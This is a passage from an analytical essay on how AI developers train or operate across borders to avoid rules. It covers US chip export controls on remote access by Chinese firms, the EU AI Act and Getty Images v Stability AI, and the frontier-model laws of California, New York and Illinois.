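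The rule also introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced AI models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer published the weights for anyone to download. The control applied to some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. On paper, a Chinese developer that trained such a model in Malaysia would have needed an American licence to take the weights to China.

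Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) calls the scheme an ambitious framework for managing the spread of AI. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) objected to a worldwide licensing regime with country quotas. It rejected the government's assurance that the rule would leave most AI technology unaffected, and complained that the controls covered mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of their use or how few chips a customer had.

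The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May and promised a replacement. The bureau argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

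The replacement took eighteen months. Until then the Diffusion Rule was formally in the regulations, but nobody enforced it. Because the rule repeated older guidance, exporters were unsure which parts of that guidance still applied. Nobody ever tested the caps or the 7 per cent limit in practice.

### Chinese developers in South-East Asia

Three newspaper reports from 2025 describe Chinese companies using the gap. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training an AI model. Their employer, which the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips.

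In November the same newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the servers and rented out their capacity. That month the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres. It did not report how many chips either company used.

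On the facts reported, these arrangements were lawful at the time if the companies obeyed the limits on military use. Wiley says US export controls did not then bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would have required a licence. The government has since taken a stricter view of some earlier deployments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the government's assertions about their legal status "contestable".

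In 2023 the region had little computing power of the kind rented there in 2025. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the locations where six large cloud companies offered AI chips in October 2023. They found eleven in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil combined. None had the H100, then Nvidia's best chip for training, and only two, both in Singapore, had its predecessor, the A100. Malaysia's only location had a chip from 2017. They did not count private data centres or the number of chips at each site, so they probably missed some capacity.

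Smugglers, by contrast, break the existing rule by sending chips to buyers who are not allowed to have them, usually with false paperwork. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. The US Justice Department had broken it up by December 2025.

A company can rent out computing power lawfully and still be suspected of smuggling chips. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. US officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers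 shipped through the city to Malaysia. As of mid-November 2026, the American criminal investigation was still open.

The case was also politically important. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, and the US government issued new rules the following week.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the bureau published it. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen such an arrangement. The rule follows a recent executive order in replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout.

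An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they are for a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or the other listed countries. The rule goes by the location of the customer's ultimate parent company, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The bureau will consider applications case by case and may approve some.

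"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would total about seven times the threshold.

A Chinese company can still rent enough chips below the threshold for research or a small model, but not enough to train a frontier model in any useful time. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. If 760 of them achieve 40 per cent of that speed, they do about 3 × 10^17 operations a second together. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which California treats a model as frontier.

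A company might try to stay below the threshold by spreading its work over several sites, so the rule counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites that share work over a network as if they were one facility. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be important subjects in the comments.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Jakarta bought chips for Indonesian customers and later begins renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the change of use requires a licence. This applies even if the present owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

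Companies can still use rented chips for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The bureau considers these less dangerous than other AI systems. This exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips, which is harder to check from outside than their location. For example, a social media company might want to run a recommendation system and train a language model in the same building.

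A second part of the rule is territorial. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The table uses Malaysia as an example to compare the position before and after the rule.

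| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Selling advanced chips to a buyer in China | Licence | Licence |
| Selling them to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| Selling them to a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers above the threshold | No licence in practice | Licence |
| Selling them to a Malaysian data centre with no Chinese customers | No licence in practice | Licence |
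| Selling them to an American-owned data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No licence in practice | No licence, but reports |
| Taking a trained model from Malaysia to China | No licence in practice | No licence |

The new rule also makes it harder for chip designers in certain countries to have advanced chips made by foreign manufacturers. Without this restriction, a company that could neither buy nor rent Nvidia's chips might have designed its own and had them made abroad.

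Most of the Diffusion Rule is gone, including its quotas and its control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau kept a licence exception for manufacturing advanced chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for those chips. The new rule returns to licensing exports to particular destinations and adds a control on particular customers, wherever the data centre is. As of early December 2026, the United States has no worldwide licence requirement for exporting advanced chips.

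The United States has even relaxed one of its restrictions on China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the Bureau would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, and the Bureau now considers those applications case by case. If Chinese companies can get H200s at home, they have less reason to rent them abroad, just as couples had less reason to go to Gretna when England relaxed its marriage law. The most advanced chips, including Blackwell, are still unavailable to them.

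### The bill in Congress

The November rule controls the supply of chips to data centres that serve Chinese customers, but it does not treat remote access as an export. Wiley notes that the rule narrows the position taken in 2009 without overturning it. A Chinese company renting chips inside the United States appears to be outside the rule, since nobody has exported those chips or transferred them within a foreign country.

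The *Remote Access Security Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill before Congress, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let the government control remote access directly. Congress Docket's summary of the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction. The connecting factor would then be the use of the chip, which the government could regulate without a shipment or transfer.

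Representative Michael Lawler introduced the bill in April 2025, arguing that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. A Republican and a Democrat had already introduced a Senate version. Senator Dave McCormick argues in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access. The Senate has not passed either version.

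The bill could still matter now that the rule is in force, because a later administration could withdraw the rule as easily as the present one withdrew its predecessor's. A statute would be harder to undo, although this one would give the government a power it would not have to use.

### What host countries can do

In July 2025, before the United States imposed its new licence requirement, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, would need a permit and have to give at least 30 days' notice. The rule helps Malaysia prevent smugglers from moving chips through the country to China. It does not restrict a Chinese company that rents chips in Johor, because those chips stay in Malaysia.

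The Isle of Man's law of 1757 went further by making foreign couples wait three months before they could marry. An equivalent Malaysian law would restrict foreign customers as well as chips. Malaysia has less reason to want one, because the data centres bring in investment and rent, and the customers do Malaysia no obvious harm.

The United States is trying to give other countries a reason to stop evasion of its chip export controls. Under the November rule, it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It could also blacklist the companies involved. The Isle of Man's neighbours had published no such list of penalties when Tynwald complained in its preamble that the marriage trade had made the island unpopular with them.

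Cooperation from the host country would make US controls much easier to enforce. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out that a government can enforce its rules more easily on data centres within its territory than on those abroad, where other governments may contest its authority. Malaysian officials can enter a building in Johor and ask who is using it, whereas American officials need an invitation or have to rely on the operator to identify its customers.

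### Does renting abroad defeat the control?

John Moolenaar, chairman of the congressional Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for "closing dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years". The government argues that large amounts of rented computing power can train models for cyber-espionage, weapons development and other military uses. If the control is meant to limit the models that China can build, it makes little difference whether the chips are in Shanghai or Johor.

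People who defend renting reply that it leaves the United States with much more influence than selling chips to China would. A chip in Shanghai is beyond American reach, but the operator of a data centre in Johor can cut off a customer and depends on American suppliers for its next generation of chips. Rental income helps operators pay for those chips, and Chinese engineers who rent continue to write software for Nvidia's hardware. If they can no longer rent, they have a stronger reason to switch to Chinese chips, which the United States cannot control.

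The November rule is evidence of this influence. The US government can order foreign data centres to apply for a licence within 90 days because most of them will want to buy more American chips. It would not have this influence over a data centre in China that used Huawei chips. But the influence has an effect only if the government is willing to use it, and it was unwilling to for most of the period when Chinese developers were training models in South-East Asia.

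Gomes argues more broadly against restriction, because people who lose access to a lawful service often move to unsupervised suppliers, leaving regulators knowing less. He would rather keep demand in monitored data centres and use security features in the chips. His main subject is the publication of model weights, and his evidence is better at showing that evasion occurs than at showing how much of it restrictions cause. A smuggling network worth $160 million is serious, but at roughly $30,000 a chip that is about 5,000 chips, and smugglers would struggle to supply everyone who now rents.

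Both sides can cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released a powerful model, R1, in January 2025. Gomes takes R1 as evidence that export controls alone cannot prevent the development of highly capable models. But one strong model from a company short of chips does not show how many more models Chinese companies would have built with an unrestricted supply. Alibaba and ByteDance probably would not have paid to train models abroad if equally good chips had been available at home.

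### What crossing costs and what comes home

In the decision rule, S is the advantage of using the best American chips over whatever a developer can get at home. Chinese-made chips, older stocks and perhaps licensed H200s reduce S. C includes the rent, intermediaries' fees, the trouble of moving data and staff, and the risk that the operator will cut the developer off during a training run.

The company with the suitcases had to prepare its data, fly four engineers to Malaysia and set up a local company to rent the servers. This took much more effort than walking from Carlisle to Gretna, but the expense was small compared with the cost of 300 servers.

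According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the engineers returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of data, including their model's weights. That much data fits on one small drive or can be sent over a fast internet connection in a few hours. The American government did not stop them, because it was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule's control on weights, which might not have covered their model anyway.

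Recognition was not in doubt either. A model's weights produce the same outputs in Beijing as in Johor, and no Chinese court or ministry has to certify that the training was valid under American law. For Chinese developers p was therefore close to 1, and the last term of the decision rule, (1 − p)V, was close to zero, so they only needed to compare S with C.

England could have closed the Gretna trade by refusing to recognise the marriages. The United States has no equivalent option, because the models are most valuable in China. It could ban models trained in this way from the American market, but a company that mainly serves Chinese customers would lose little. The November rule therefore acts on C by raising the cost of renting at a useful scale. If the bureau refuses a licence and the data centre obeys, the company cannot rent there at all.

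The rule cannot affect models that Chinese companies have already trained. A data centre in Jakarta may have to turn away a Chinese customer in February 2027, but the customer will keep the weights it has already copied and can go on improving them in China with whatever chips it has.

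## Training abroad and selling at home: the EU AI Act and Getty Images v Stability AI

Stable Diffusion, an AI model that makes pictures from written descriptions, became available to the public for download in August 2022. Stability AI, the English company behind it, had supplied the computing power for its training, using Amazon servers outside the United Kingdom. The training involved copying a very large number of photographs from the internet, which might well have been unlawful in Britain without the owners' permission. British users could still download the finished model.

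A developer who trains a model where a rule does not apply, and then offers it where the rule does, is doing much what English couples did at Gretna. The United States could not stop Chinese developers by rejecting their models, because the customers were in China. The European Union and the United Kingdom have more influence over models offered to their own residents. The EU's AI Act sets conditions on the sale, whereas liability under British copyright law depends mainly on where the copying takes place.

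### The European market as the connecting factor

Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, usually called the AI Act, distinguishes AI systems, which are finished products, from general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 2 covers anyone who places either on the EU market, wherever they are established. Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024), an online copy of the article with its definitions, defines placing on the market as making a system or model available in the Union for the first time. This applies whether or not the provider charges for it.

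It therefore doesn't matter where a model is trained. A company that trains a model in Texas and sells subscriptions in Lyon has the same duties as a French competitor. If the competitor moved its training to Morocco but kept its French customers, it would save nothing under the Act, so S in the decision rule would be zero.

Article 2 also covers providers and users of AI systems outside the Union if the system's output is used in the Union. Recital 22 explains that a European company might send data to a contractor abroad, who could process it with an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk and return the results without the system ever entering the Union. Without this clause, a German employer could, for example, avoid the rules on recruitment software by emailing its job applications to a firm in India.

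According to the recital, the clause is meant to prevent circumvention. The recital limits the clause to output "intended" for use in the Union. Article 2 doesn't include that word, and the difference could matter to a foreign company whose output reaches Europe without its knowledge. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals don't bind anyone on their own, but that courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

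### Duties on general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A provider who publishes the model's weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

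The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. A Chinese company can rent about 760 H100 chips abroad without triggering the new American licence rule, and those chips would reach 10^25 operations in about a year. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

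A provider may release a model without waiting for approval, so none of this is licensing. A provider outside the Union must also appoint a representative inside it. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company can't reduce the fine by booking its European sales through a foreign subsidiary.

### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. According to its recitals, late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

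| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | In force since February 2025 |
| New bans on intimate images and child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | Duties in force; the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models released earlier | Providers have until 2 August 2027 |
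| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own EU safety rules | From 2 August 2028 |

The German employer in the example therefore has another year before there are any high-risk duties to avoid.

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a developer gains nothing by settling in the member state with the most relaxed regulator. The Omnibus extended the exclusive powers of the Commission's AI Office to many AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model.

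The AI Office's powers over those systems include requests for information, on-site inspections and fines. An inspection in California would presumably need American cooperation, just as American officials need help to inspect a data centre in Johor. But a developer with European customers could lose sales if it refuses.

Published weights are harder to control. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. The Omnibus allows for this in its new bans. If users bypass a provider's safeguards, the corrective measures the provider must take depend partly on how it released the system, including whether it was open-source.

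### Copyright rules for copies made elsewhere

EU copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for computer analysis, unless the owner has reserved that right. A photographer can reserve it with a machine-readable notice on a website. Under recital 106 of the AI Act, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should respect these reservations, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. The stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU market by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

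Developers can object that American law governs a copy made in Virginia, and that the EU is exporting its own copyright rules. The EU answers that it regulates the sale. Cars sold in Europe have to meet European standards wherever they are made, and manufacturers can choose not to sell there.

The duty is weaker than the recital suggests. Article 53, the binding text, requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It does not make the model itself an illegal copy or give a photographer in Milan a new right to sue over copying in Virginia. The Commission has to decide whether a provider's policy is good enough.

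Most large developers chose to stay in the European market. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes a chapter on copyright. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went well beyond the Act, but it must still comply with the Act itself.

### Developers who kept models out of Europe

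Some developers have withheld products from the EU. In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

That September, Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models withheld the multimodal versions from individuals domiciled in the EU and from companies with their principal place of business there. An engineer domiciled in Milan could not avoid the restriction by downloading the file on holiday in New York. Meta had used the same test, domicile, that England had used since 2023 to stop its 17-year-olds from marrying in Scotland. The licence still allowed Europeans to use products that other companies had built with the models.

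Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licences for several of its Hunyuan models. Other companies delayed their products in the EU. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American and British launch. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU about two months later. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back several AI features from EU customers, and brought its main AI features to iPhones there in April 2025.

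These cases are poor evidence about the AI Act. Google was dealing with the Irish data protection regulator, and Apple blamed an EU competition law, the Digital Markets Act. Meta's main dispute was over using Europeans' posts as training data. It still planned to release the models in Britain, where data protection law is almost the same, so regulators' attitudes may have mattered as much as the text of the law. All these decisions came before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

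They are better evidence of how companies respond to any rule that depends on where a product is sold. These companies stayed out of the European market or entered it late, and European users bore part of the loss. None of them tried to escape by moving a laboratory or a data centre, because that would not have helped. In the decision rule, a company that leaves the market gives up V, the value of selling there, with certainty.

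That may explain why some of the longest exclusions involved models that their developers gave away. Meta earned little directly from Europeans who downloaded Llama, so it had little to lose by excluding them. OpenAI and Google, which sell subscriptions and advertising, soon brought their products to Europe.

A licence can't physically keep a model out of Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company takes on the duties of the model's provider. It may have trouble fulfilling them, since only the original developer knows how the model was trained.

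### Models that never reach the market

The Act's biggest gap in dealing with frontier models is that it does not cover a model that a company abroad uses only internally. A developer in California might use its most capable model to write software and run research for months before releasing it, or might never release it. The duties to test the model and report incidents do not apply because the company has not placed it on the EU market.

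Recital 97 makes a similar exception even within the Union. The duties for general-purpose models do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal work that is not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if this use does not affect people's rights. The Act also generally does not cover research, testing and development before release.

The clause on output leaves this gap open. It covers AI systems, and most of the duties it imposes depend on what the system is for. If a company uses an unreleased model in California to write part of a computer program and then sells the program in Germany, that sale does not require the model's developer to assess the model for systemic risk. Someone outside Europe could also use a model that has never been on sale in Europe to attack a European hospital's computers.

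The EU could try to cover such models by making its rules follow a developer wherever it works, as the Royal Marriages Act followed George II's descendants. But most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and the EU lacks the kind of personal authority over them that the British Crown had over a prince. Its influence comes from controlling access to its market, so it has the least influence over a company that isn't selling anything.

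### Getty's claim about training

Getty Images, which licenses photographs and video, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023. Stability accepted that at least some images from Getty's websites had been used to train Stable Diffusion. The High Court had to decide whether British copyright law applied.

The High Court set out the facts in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). LAION, a non-profit registered in Hamburg, had assembled a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images, each with a caption. Researchers from universities in Munich and Heidelberg designed the model, and Stability gave two of them remote access to its cluster of Amazon servers. To train the model, the developers had to download the linked images and store copies on those servers.

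Getty originally claimed that this copying infringed its copyright. British law's exception for analysing works by computer covers only non-commercial research, so a company training a commercial model in Britain would have had good reason to worry. But British copyright law applies to copies made in Britain. It made no difference that Stability was an English company, just as a couple's English domicile did not prevent them from marrying by declaration in Scotland.

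Getty dropped the claim at the end of the trial in June 2025, accepting that it had no evidence that any training or development had taken place in the United Kingdom. Professor Farid, one of the technical experts, explained that developers typically keep the training data on a desktop or laptop in the early stages of a project. Copying of that kind in London would have mattered to the claim, but a photographer has to bring an expensive lawsuit to find out where a developer did its work.

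Getty also dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's output, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the infringing pictures. The court therefore never decided whether training a commercial model in Britain on unlicensed photographs is lawful. In December 2025, the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) formally dismissed the abandoned claims. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had the order record that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest a court had ruled on them.

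### Why the model was not an infringing copy

British copyright law bars imports of goods made abroad to avoid it. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, nobody may import an "infringing copy" into the United Kingdom for business if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. Section 27(3) defines the term to include an article that would have infringed copyright if made in the United Kingdom, even if it was lawfully made elsewhere. A publisher who prints a British novel without permission in a country with no copyright law cannot ship the books to London and sell them.

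Section 27(3) reverses the rule that made the Gretna trade possible. Under that rule, an English court judged a wedding's form by the law of the place where it was held. Section 27(3) requires the court to treat an imported article as if it had been made in Britain and to judge it by British law.

Getty argued that the section covered Stable Diffusion. It said that the article was the model's weights, and that making them had required repeated copying of Getty's photographs, which would have infringed copyright if done in Britain. Getty said it did not matter whether the finished weights contained any of the photographs. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) calls this a novel attempt to overcome the territoriality of copyright.

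Stability argued that an "article" had to be a physical object, and that a model containing no copies could not be an infringing copy. It called Getty's interpretation "exorbitant" and said that the model had never had "the slightest acquaintance" with a British copyright work.

The judge rejected Stability's first argument, holding that electronic files could be articles and that downloading a model in Britain could count as importing it. But she accepted the second, holding that an infringing copy must be a copy (Sookman 2025). The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her conclusion that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

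The expert evidence supported this. The full LAION dataset takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the weights of the first public versions of Stable Diffusion take up 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times less. The subsets used for training contained around three billion image links in total, so the weights amount to roughly one byte per picture, the size of a single letter of plain text.

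The experts on both sides agreed that a model like Stable Diffusion can memorise individual images, especially those that appear many times in the training data. But there was no evidence that it had memorised any of Getty's works, and Getty did not argue that it had. Another claimant with evidence of memorisation might win.

In November 2025 a German court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and so contained copies of them. Mills & Reeve, a British law firm, expects the case to interest the English courts, although it does not bind them. If a model contains copies, importing its weights also imports the copies, so a developer gains much less by training it abroad.

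Getty won a small part of the case. Some versions of Stable Diffusion had produced images with Getty's watermarks, and the court found that this infringed Getty's trade marks. According to Getty's statement in Press Gazette, the court held Stability responsible, not the users who had requested the images. Trade mark law applied because the watermarked images reached people in Britain, regardless of where Stability had trained the model.

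Rules about a model's output can reach foreign developers in the same way. An adviser to the EU's highest court suggested in a non-binding 2026 opinion that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

### What each side wanted

Getty argued that if AI companies could exploit photographers' work without regard to their rights, the creative industries would face "an existential threat". It denied wanting to curtail AI development, and since 2023 it has sold its own image generator, trained only on licensed pictures. Getty has a commercial interest, since it pays for material that competitors may be taking for free. But this also strengthens its argument, because a company that obeys the stricter rule has to compete at home with one that avoided it.

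Stability called the original lawsuit an "overt threat" to its business and to generative AI. Lewis Silkin points out that if Getty had won its claim about imports, every generative model trained on unlicensed copyright works could have become an infringing copy when someone downloaded it in the United Kingdom. A developer that had followed American law in America would then have needed permission from British copyright owners to distribute its model in Britain.

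After the judgment, DWF (2025), another law firm, quoted a lawyer's complaint that Stability had avoided copyright owners' rights "on a technicality". The complaint is too dismissive, because where copying happens has always been central to copyright law. But the practical result is odd. A company that trains a model in Britain without licences risks a lawsuit, while *Sidley Discusses the UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* (Gringras and Righini, 2025) concludes that it faces "little legal threat" inside the United Kingdom if it trains the same model on rented American servers.

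### The appeal and British policy

In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She called this a pure question of law that no court had considered before and on which reasonable lawyers might disagree. By then each side had spent more than £7 million, according to *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025). Stability had also retired every disputed version of the model, so the appeal mainly matters for other models.

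Getty's case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, and Pinsent Masons previewed the hearing in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Mills & Reeve expects the two most important questions to be whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy and whether Stable Diffusion contains copies of Getty's works. Even if Getty wins, the court will not have to decide whether training in Britain is lawful.

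If Getty won and downloads became unlawful, a developer could still keep its weights in Virginia and sell access to British customers, because the High Court held that using a model on a foreign server over the internet does not import it. Stability already offered such access through DreamStudio, a website hosted outside the United Kingdom, as well as letting people download the weights. Making downloads unlawful would hurt developers who publish their weights more than those who keep them secret. American export controls left a similar gap for rented chips until November 2026.

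Parliament could close both gaps. In January 2025 the House of Lords voted for an amendment, proposed by Baroness Kidron, to make AI developers with links to the United Kingdom comply with British copyright law wherever they trained their models. Its wording closely followed recital 106 of the EU AI Act. The government opposed the amendment, and the House of Commons removed it.

In December 2024 the government proposed the opposite remedy, which was to let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out. That would have brought British law closer to the EU's and reduced the reason to train abroad, much as England reduced the reason to marry in Scotland by relaxing its own rules. After strong objections from musicians, writers and other rights holders, the government said in March 2026 that this was no longer its preferred option, but it did not choose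 a replacement.

### Do developers choose a country for its copyright law?

Japan and Singapore give developers much more freedom than Britain does. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has allowed people to use a work for purposes other than enjoying it, such as data analysis, as long as this does not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for computational data analysis if the user has lawful access to the work, and a contract cannot remove this right. Both exceptions cover commercial use.

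There is little sign that these countries' copyright laws have attracted much training, as they should have if copyright law strongly influenced where developers trained. Nearly two years after Singapore's exception took effect, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found few advanced AI chips in the large cloud companies' data centres there. Singapore had also restricted new data centres for several years, so the exception may have had little chance to make a difference. The Chinese companies that later trained models in the region came for the hardware.

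OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in 2024, but the office serves Japanese customers, and we can infer little from it about where the company trains its models. A developer that trained in Japan because of Article 30-4 would have reason not to say so, since rights holders elsewhere might use the admission in a campaign against it. The lack of public examples is therefore not strong evidence that no developer has done so.

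Stability chose the United States, where it says Stable Diffusion was trained. It says it provided the servers to support academic and other non-profit researchers, and nothing in the High Court's judgment suggests that it chose servers there because of copyright law. Amazon's American data centres offered plenty of computing power, and a developer who can rent servers over the internet need not move any employees. That keeps C low, but it also means that prices and chip supply can easily outweigh a difference in copyright law.

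The United States was also a less certain haven than Japan or Singapore. It has no exception for AI training, so developers rely on fair use, a general defence that courts apply case by case. In June 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and the company later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. In 2026 a court ruled against Ross, a legal research company that had trained its system on another company's editorial work, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's* (2026).

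Getty is also suing Stability in the United States, where Stability says the training took place. According to Travers Smith, Getty plans to use the English court's findings there, including those about the use of its pictures in training. Getty spent more than £7 million in London without getting a ruling on the training itself, but it can still seek one in the United States.

The people who assembled the data face a separate case in Germany. A stock photographer has sued the non-profit behind a dataset of 5.85 billion images and captions, the same number as in LAION's, and the Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). Collecting the links, copying the pictures and distributing the model can each fall under a different country's law, so a developer who moves only the training may still be subject to the strictest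 of them.

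## US state AI laws and the developers they reach

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but most American states have not. Of the AI cases, the US states are the closest to England and Scotland. A developer can move from San Francisco to Austin without anyone's permission, as a couple could travel from London to Gretna, and Congress can override state law on interstate trade, much as Westminster could override Scots marriage law. But a developer that moved to Austin and kept its customers in California, New York and Illinois would probably still have to obey all three laws.

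### What the three laws require

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use almost the same definitions as California's law and the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. All three laws count later fine-tuning towards that threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a large company can't avoid these duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

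A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The laws define this as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model doing one of several listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

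Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The EU AI Act does not cover such models if the company uses them only outside the EU.

Smaller frontier developers must publish a report when they release a model and must tell the state about serious incidents. But the penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would face no fine under those clauses.

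| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Connecting factor | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None stated, except that the filing duty covers models developed, deployed or operated in Illinois |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
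| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Filing to operate | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Exemption for universities | No | Academic research at accredited New York colleges | No |

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

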